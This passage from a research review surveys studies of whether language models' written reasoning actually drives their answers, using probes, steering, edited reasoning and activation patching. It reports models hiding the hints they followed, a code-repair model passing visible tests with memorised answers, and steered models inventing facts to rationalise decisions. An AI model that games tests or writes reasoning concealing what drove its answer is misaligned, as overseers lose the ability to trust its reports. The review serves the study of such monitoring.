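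- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

A rationale can meet one of these conditions without the others. A justification may be enough to predict the answer even though the model never used it, and a rationale the model did use may omit something else in the prompt that affected the answer.

Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, runs the model normally during reinforcement learning, but only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to weight updates. A second method blocks attention from the answer to the prompt, and a third blocks only the learning signal along that route. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during training, which makes it a less reliable direct source for the answer.

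In one experiment, a small model learned to solve arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to "a Stanford professor". The guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention them much more often. To test whether the reasoning influenced the answer, Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. Under ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, changing the reasoning had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt.

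On a code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised answers whichever method Jia and colleagues used, but CoT Gradient made the reasoning reveal this trick far more often. On general mathematics problems with a seven-billion-parameter model, CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training. When Jia and colleagues added wrong hints at test time, both models followed them about equally often, but the CoT Gradient model's reasoning showed the hint's influence in about 90% of those cases. CoT Gradient avoids the losses that Viteri and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K, but it gives up the guarantee that the answer comes through the reasoning, so a new question could still lead the model to answer directly from the prompt.

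### Translating the question into a program

Another way to close the path is to replace the model that answers with ordinary software. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, have a language model translate the question into a program, which an interpreter then runs. In one example, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that, and the question is how many minutes Royce takes. The model writes:

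1. minutes_rob = 2 * 60
2. minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
3. answer = minutes_royce

The interpreter returns 280, which is correct. An ordinary chain of thought for the same question mixed up hours and minutes and reached 120.

The program also contains comments in plain English that divide the question into smaller ones. For other tasks, the model writes in a different formal language, such as a logic language for questions about facts or a planning language for a household robot. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) describes the same division of work into planning, which extracts the variables and their relations, and execution, which a language model or an external solver can do.

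Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The last column shows what happened when Codex wrote the program but also had to give the answer itself:

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Program and interpreter | Program without interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
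| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 39.5% |
| SayCan (robot plans) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% | – |

Closing the direct path therefore raised accuracy on most tasks, unlike in the free-text pipelines. The interpreter calculates without mistakes, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by 50.8 points. It helps much less when the hard part is knowing facts. On StrategyQA, 29% of the errors that Lyu and colleagues examined were syntax errors, probably because Codex had seen little of the logic language in training. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of formal language strongly affects how well such systems reason.

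An interpreter also gives a stronger guarantee than a second language model. Its rules are fixed, so it cannot learn a private encoding together with the writer, and anyone can run the program to confirm that it produces the answer. But the guarantee covers only the code. The interpreter ignores the English comments, so they need not match the code, and a user who reads only the comments is reading an ordinary free-text explanation. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K, Date Understanding and SayCan.

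*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design for logic problems and describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the formulation is wrong, the solver's answer still follows from it, so the formulation still accurately describes how the solver reached its answer, even though it misrepresents the problem the user asked about.

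Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step remains unexplained. The language model processes the whole question before it writes the program, and could already have reached an answer by then. It might write "answer = 280" with no calculation, and the program would run. An answer reached early could also influence the program less obviously. For the question of whether an apple would sink in water, the program in the paper gives the apple a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, compares them and returns "No". A model already inclined towards "Yes" could give the apple a density of 1.2 instead, and the interpreter would run the program as written and return the wrong answer.

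A correct answer also does not show that the program's contents are right. Lyu and colleagues asked people to check programs that had led to correct answers. The reviewers judged more than 90% fully correct for mathematics problems, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer is easy to get right by luck. For example, the system correctly returned "True" when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain listed Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan.

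## Do reasoning models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, but it can still answer directly from the question without using that reasoning. It may also settle on an answer internally before it writes the first word, then write reasoning that leads to that answer. The text may not reveal either, so researchers look for early decisions inside the network.

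### Probes and steering

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of those numbers predicts something, such as the model's final answer.

One kind of probe compares average activations. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that just before the reasoning they averaged (3, 1) for questions the model later answers "yes" and (1, 2) for questions it answers "no". The difference, w = (2, −1), is the probe's direction. The probe scores a new activation by the cosine of its angle with w. An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 0.66 and one of (1, 3) scores −0.14, so a "yes" is more likely for the first, according to the probe.

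A probe may correctly predict a model's answer before the model has chosen it. For example, when a model is asked whether a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism, its activations may encode that iPhones are recent. A probe could use this to predict "yes", even if the model reaches that answer only while reasoning.

Activation steering tests whether the direction w affects the answer by adding a multiple of w to the activation while the model runs. This is the same kind of intervention as overwriting a rationale, applied to an internal state. For example, adding 2w to (1, 3) gives (5, 1), which scores 0.79. If the answer flips, w can influence it. But any large push might disrupt the model, so the experiment also needs pushes of the same size in other directions for comparison.

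### Steering yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied both methods to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models can write a chain of thought but are not reasoning models. The probe read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, where an AUROC of 0.5 would be chance:

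| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed when "..." replaced the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Check a logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

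The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The other four models' probes also did worst there, scoring between 0.69 and 0.78, although reasoning improved those models' accuracy more on another task. On the sports task, the final answer was highly predictable before the reasoning, yet removing the reasoning changed about half of the 50 answers tested. A probe's success therefore does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

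For the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations along w, towards the opposite answer, at every token it wrote. As a control, they pushed in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes flipped fewer answers. The flip rate under random pushes generally levelled off at about 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

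The steered models often wrote reasoning to match their changed answers. One invented the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sports sentence look plausible. Others stated correct premises and drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that both patterns show a changed decision, not a general breakdown. However, they also report that when a language model classified a random sample of 200 steered responses, it found false premises with a valid conclusion in 47, true premises with an invalid conclusion in 40, and false premises with an invalid conclusion in 108. Breakdown was therefore common, at least with all steering strengths combined.

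The push also continued while the model wrote its answer, so some flips may have come from making the word "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment, without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer in future work.

Cox and colleagues ran the same tests on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was less accurate than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC was above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the written text. The steering method could also explain why so few answers flipped. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and the researchers in the next experiment left it out of their steering tests because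 they thought it needed a different technique.

### Steering the decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 100% by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. In some of the others, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning.

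The researchers then steered each model on 100 new examples in each direction. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength they tried:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure at full strength is 11%. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but it does not show that the original direction represents a finished decision. Steering any feature relevant to tool use, such as whether a suitable tool seems to be available, could have the same effect.

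Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning. On When2Call, the same steering induced a tool call in 29% of cases without reasoning, compared with 62% with it. If the model had already decided before it began reasoning, writing the reasoning should not make the decision easier to change. Steering therefore probably works partly by changing the reasoning text, although a longer output also gives it more tokens to act on.

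The steered models' reasoning often rationalised the new decision. When a user asked for "Baby Shark" to be played and the only tool available was a volume control, the unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the steered responses with the originals and agreed on the main change in 58 of Qwen's induced tool calls on When2Call. Qwen had invented facts or intentions in 53 of these, and had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it in the other five.

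Suppressed calls showed a different pattern. In 18 of the 27 Qwen cases on which the judges agreed on the same benchmark, the main change was longer hesitation. For example, when asked to find a hair salon in Pleasanton, the model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state and did not call the tool. This difference may come partly from the task, since a model needs a made-up reason to call an unsuitable tool but only a doubt to avoid calling a suitable one.

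### A decision, or information that will lead to one?

Probes may detect task-relevant features instead of a decision. When Cox and colleagues looked up which words their probe directions made more likely, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than answer labels. They accept that the probes find concepts like plausibility, but argue that such a concept can count as the "pre-committed answer" if an observer could infer the answer from it. This is a loose use of "commitment". On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, substituting misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model.

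A useful control is to see how well the question's wording alone predicts the decision. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent:

| Version of the model | Text-only classifier | Probe before any output | Probe after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
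| Trained to decide directly | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

The probe easily detected an early decision in the version trained to decide directly. In the reasoning version, it detected little beyond what could be predicted from the words of the conversation alone. This is good evidence that the decision formed during the reasoning, at least in a form a linear probe can read. The later score of 0.976 is weaker evidence, because by then the probe could have picked up the decision from the reasoning text.

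In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a signal that predicts whether a model's solution will be wrong but may not cause the error. After the first step of a maths solution by Qwen2.5-3B, a probe predicted whether the solution would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. Steering away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most four points in the two models tested. The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

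The strongest test doesn't fully support this. Blending activations from correct solutions into new attempts cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%, but an intervention that stops a model from producing coherent text cannot show what the signal does in normal use. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages fit a test of about 15 problems, so the gain could be only two more correct answers.

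A model's early leaning can also differ from its final answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, even though the car has to be there. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in five of six runs that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that reasoning occasionally overrides a default. But the oracle read "drive" in only three of those six runs even when its input included the recommendation, so it may be bad at detecting that answer.

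### The commitment boundary

A model can also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for this point by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. Suppose the model's confidence in its preferred answer is 0.10 with no reasoning, then 0.14, 0.12, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.92 after successive sentences. The third sentence is the commitment boundary because it brings the largest rise in confidence, 0.74.

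They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at one sentence, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then dropped it. Reasoning with such a detour averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 without one.

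Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this claim, because it shows only that confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. In the example above, the midpoint is 0.51, so a later fall from 0.92 to 0.60 would still meet this condition. On a set of hard mathematics problems, corrupting half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of gpt-oss-20b's answers, so this text sometimes affects the answer. The researchers also warn against treating it as useless, since it may help the model calibrate its confidence or handle later questions.

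The experiment also provides little evidence about decisions made before the reasoning starts, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning. They kept only those where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

The change can be less sudden on other tasks. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a simple grid game and checked its preferred move throughout the reasoning. The preference switched 6.0 times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. When the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. Even so, when the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning, whereas editing its activations had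 limited effect.

**Stopping early.** Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the boundary, so that a model could stop reasoning once it had settled on an answer. On held-out examples from the mathematics problems used for training, the probe saved a median of 35% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen and 55% for Gemma. However, it detected the boundary poorly in Gemma, firing too early in 16% of solutions and missing it in 25%. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

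### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, with the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

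If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model is still writing as though undecided when its answer is already predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise, so a score near zero means that the two improve together:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
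|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning progressed. Difficulty also depends on the model. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict answers to the same MMLU questions earlier in the reasoning of larger models.

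Scalena and colleagues, in contrast, found that the model family mattered more than the task. The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues removed the questions models could already answer without reasoning, which are the most likely to produce performative reasoning.

The model sometimes changed its answer after the probe had become highly confident. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code prints, the probe reached 90% confidence in one answer, but the model then cited a difference between Python versions and changed its answer. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not high throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty.

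Boppana and colleagues also found that linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance at arbitrary points in the reasoning, while probes that learned to combine information from many tokens worked well. A simple probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model has not settled on an answer. Because the researchers did not steer either model, their results for these large models show when the answer becomes predictable but do not establish what causes the model to give that answer.

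### A model trained to justify a given answer

These methods would be easier to trust if they detected a model known to reason backwards from its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built such a model from OLMo-3-7B-Think in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They trained it to write ordinary step-by-step solutions to puzzles, date calculations and grid problems, with the correct answer included in the prompt. They chose tasks that another small model, Qwen3-4B, got right less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it.

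Their test measures how much the probability of the answer falls when the model has to skip the reasoning. If p is the probability with reasoning and q the probability without it, then

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

A score near 1 means that the answer needs the reasoning, and a score near 0 means that it does not. But because the formula compares logarithms, it can exaggerate tiny differences when both probabilities are high:

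| Probability with reasoning | Probability without reasoning | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the model gives the answer a probability close to 1 either way, yet the score makes the reasoning look essential. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's scores with its scores before training, measured in standard deviations. On all three tasks, the post-hoc model's necessity scores differed from those of a normally trained model, and the gap grew as training went on. Two other tests reword the reasoning or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. They are meant to detect other faults, and Liu and colleagues did not firmly predict how the post-hoc model would score on them.

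This case was easy to detect because the prompt still contained the correct answer after Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. A model that forms a hidden decision by itself has no answer in the prompt to copy. The experiment did not test whether probes or steering would detect the post-hoc model.

Necessity is also limited as a test for hidden decisions because it compares two separate runs, one with reasoning and one without. A model that can answer an easy question without reasoning may still work out the answer in its reasoning when it is allowed to reason. Necessity would still be high if a model needed the extra computation but reached its answer early in the text and spent the rest justifying it.

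## Does changing the written reasoning change the answer?

Probes can show when an answer becomes predictable, but not whether the text that follows still affects it. A more direct test is to edit the reasoning, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits that researchers still use. It illustrates them with a model asked what 5! equals, whose original reasoning is "5! = 1x2x3x4x5. 1x2x3x4x5 = 120. So the final answer is 120."

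| Edit | Text after the edit | What the edit tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 5! = 1x2x3x4x5. | An answer the model had already settled on |
| Adding a mistake | 5! = 1x2x3x4x5. 1x2x3x4x5 = 100. | An answer the model had already settled on |
| Paraphrasing | 5! = 1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5. | A code hidden in the choice of words |
| Filler | … … … … | Useful computation that the text leaves out |

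If researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler, the model has to answer immediately. If they insert a mistake or paraphrase part of it, the model writes the rest of the reasoning before answering.

Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and plotted how often the answer matched the original. The area over this curve summarises how much the answers depend on the text. If 40% of answers match with no reasoning, 60% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the area is 0.35. Some of their results were:

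| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, cutting short | Area, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed over 60% of answers on AQuA but under 10% on three science tasks. The model sometimes relied on reasoning that barely improved accuracy, as on LogiQA. Filler text did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly lowered it, so the gains from reasoning did not seem to come from extra computation or from information hidden in the wording.

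Lanham and colleagues' best-known finding is that, on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger, more capable models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. However, like the necessity score, this comparison cannot show whether the larger model used its reasoning when the reasoning was present.

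### What newer models do with edited reasoning

Reasoning models often detect edits to their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that all of them could solve. The researchers interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points, made one of seven edits and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, the majority of the eight answers was still correct for nearly every problem.

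The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After one false statement about multiplying by 9, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Recovery could lengthen the reasoning, which more than doubled for six of the nine models when an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph was inserted. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, recovered on 97% of problems when it continued edited reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered on 67% when it continued edited reasoning from QwQ-32B.

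Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the meaning. In Lanham and colleagues' scheme, that would suggest a hidden code in the wording. von Recum and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that the paraphrases removed phrases like "let me check" and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and seven of the nine models wrote less.

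On questions with no correct answer, inserted text has far more influence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the model's reasoning with a decision to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, for either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (political misuse of his name). These are the shares of lists that still included the expected item:

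| Model | No insertion | Absurd reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The written text clearly affected these answers. But every insertion stated a decision as well as a reason, and the quality of the reason made little difference to the Qwen models. They may have followed "I must avoid Einstein" without using the argument for it. A model can also check an inserted error against the facts of a mathematics problem, while a request for favourite scientists gives it nothing similar to check against.

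Filler tests on newer models give intermediate results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports a filler test on models with three to eight billion parameters, using cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint. Replacing all the reasoning with a single "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B.

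The effect of a cut also depends on where it falls. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut the reasoning of eight open models at steps where the answer already seemed settled, and compared these cuts with control cuts in the same text. The removed text was mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but on tasks with heavy computation it included work that the model still needed.

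### Three explanations for an unchanged answer

If an edit to the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the error the edit introduced and corrected it. A third possibility is that the reasoning was sufficient to produce the answer but not necessary, because the model could also reach the answer directly from the question.

Combining several tests can separate these explanations. In the idealised table below, the edit breaks a necessary step in the reasoning. The model answers immediately, except in the second column of results, where it may write more before answering.

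| What the model does | Reasoning edited | Reasoning edited, more writing allowed | Question hidden | Reasoning edited and question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reasoning | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Repairs the error in writing | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |
| Has two sufficient routes | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |

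The experiments by von Recum and colleagues fall in the second column, where all three explanations predict the same answer. The expressions of doubt and the longer texts favour the repair explanation. But the researchers kept only problems that every model could solve, so some models may also have had a direct route to the answer.

In Bao and colleagues' addition experiment, GPT-3.5 followed a wrong hint despite its own written steps. This supports the first explanation, because the hint should have mattered less if those steps had been enough to determine the answer.

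A model could also repair an error internally, without writing the correction, by recomputing the step from the question as it reads. The results would then look as if the model had two routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own, and no edit to the text could distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to compare the model's internal states at the corrupted step with those from the original reasoning.

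A changed answer can mislead too. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting the reasoning short removes information as well as blocking a causal route, so the model may be guessing. The problem worsens when developers use these tests as training rewards. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut wrote less informative reasoning, which often failed to derive the answer. Those rewarded for changing their answers after an inserted mistake explored and corrected themselves less.

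### Copying the answer from the last line

A model can copy an answer stated in its written reasoning. This could explain some of the Markovian Transformer's results, and it is also a problem for tests that edit reasoning. To avoid it, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each text, because a complete paraphrase would contain the answer and "trivially lead the model to produce the same answer".

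Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how far copying can distort corruption tests. In the main experiment, Garcia took written solutions to GSM8K problems, corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus or adding one to each number, and asked Qwen 2.5-3B for the final answer. In a second version, Garcia removed the closing line, "The answer is X", and kept the calculations.

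| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

When the solution includes the answer line, the model's answer seems to depend almost entirely on the last third. Corrupting that third lowers accuracy by 76 points with the answer line in place but by only 4 points without it, and the middle third then matters most. Garcia describes this as a 19-fold reduction. The ratio is imprecise because the smaller loss is a net 12 problems out of 300, but the main result does not depend on it. The model answered only 6% of the problems correctly from the question alone, so it did need the solution in some form.

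A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer:

| Model | Steps | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Corrupted | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 99% | 5% |

When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 points in the larger one. Garcia's conclusion that the answer line matters far more than the quality of the steps therefore holds only when the answer line is correct.

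Several controls support the copying explanation:

- **Moving the wrong answer.** Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was the last step, but in only 2% when it appeared in a header before the question.
- **Adding an answer line.** Garcia wrote 60 artificial problems whose solutions did not state the answer. Adding the correct answer raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and adding a wrong one made the model follow it in 62% of cases.
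- **Using the model's own text.** Qwen 2.5-3B followed wrong answer lines about as often in solutions it had written itself (69%) as in supplied ones (63%).

Larger models copied the wrong line less often. Qwen 2.5-32B followed it in 1% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Rates of 98% to 100% for some seven-billion-parameter models exaggerate the trend, because two of those models received a more strongly worded wrong answer. With the ordinary wording, used in the first control, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 59% of cases. Garcia did not test the largest current models.

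A model that copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning may still have needed the earlier steps to write that line. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and made it answer. Accuracy was about 2% after the first step and 27% after the third, compared with 56% for complete solutions. The steps therefore contributed to the answer while the model was writing, even though a model reading the finished text may rely mainly on the end.

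This also affects how to interpret inserted mistakes. In Lanham and colleagues' version, the model writes the rest of the reasoning after the mistake, so the error can carry through to a new answer line. In a test that corrupts a finished text, the original answer line can remain and hide the effect of damaging an important step. Garcia recommends that researchers check how often the model can answer from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Repeating the test without the answer line then shows whether a different part of the text appears to matter most.

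### Following the reasoning inside the network

Causal mediation can also be measured inside a model, by copying internal states from a run with one rationale into a run with another. This is called activation patching. Suppose a model reads the same film review with two rationales of equal length. With rationale A it gives "positive" a probability of 0.10, and with rationale B a probability of 0.90. An experimenter reruns A but, after layer 12, replaces the states at the rationale's positions with those from B. If the probability rises to 0.70, the share of the change that passes through those states is

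(0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75

The share depends on which layer is patched. Patching before the first layer is the same as swapping the words, so the share is 1. Patching after the last layer gives a share of 0, because the states at those positions can no longer influence the answer. In between, the share tends to fall as information from the rationale reaches the positions that produce the answer.

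Patched states can also carry information that the words do not express. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that states from a model's reasoning on GSM8K often contained a recoverable solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that such states can yield the correct answer even when the text ends in a wrong one. A large patching effect is therefore weaker evidence that the answer depends on the written words than a change in the answer when those words are edited.

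Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turn patching into a score, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They take a run with reasoning and replace the states at the reasoning's positions with states from a run without it. The resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer is Δ_CoT. They then patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, which gives a control fall, Δ_control. At each layer,

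CMI = max(0, Δ_CoT − Δ_control) / (Δ_CoT + Δ_control)

Negative falls count as zero, and the CMI is zero if both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give a CMI of 0.5, and so do falls of 0.006 and 0.002. Yet a fall of 0.6 cuts the answer's probability by 45%, while a fall of 0.006 cuts it by only 0.6%. The CMI therefore measures how specific an effect is to the reasoning, not how large it is. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call 1 − CMI "bypass".

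Reliance on the written reasoning was clearest on some GSM8K problems. For DialoGPT-large, a conversational model from 2019, the CMI ranged from 0 on five of 20 problems to 0.87 on one, and was generally higher on problems that needed more computation. On 20 general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA, averages over all layers were much lower. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but did not have the same reasoning training, scored 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored zero. On ten TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions, no score exceeded 0.01.

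We can learn little about bypass from the TruthfulQA result, because the "reasoning" in those prompts was only "Let's think step by step," which contains no argument to bypass. The StrategyQA and GSM8K prompts used facts and solutions from the datasets, not text that the tested model had written. The prompt without reasoning is also shorter, so a position that holds reasoning in the longer prompt may hold the answer, or nothing, in the shorter one. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low CMI at one layer may mean that the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

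### Shared concepts and competing routes

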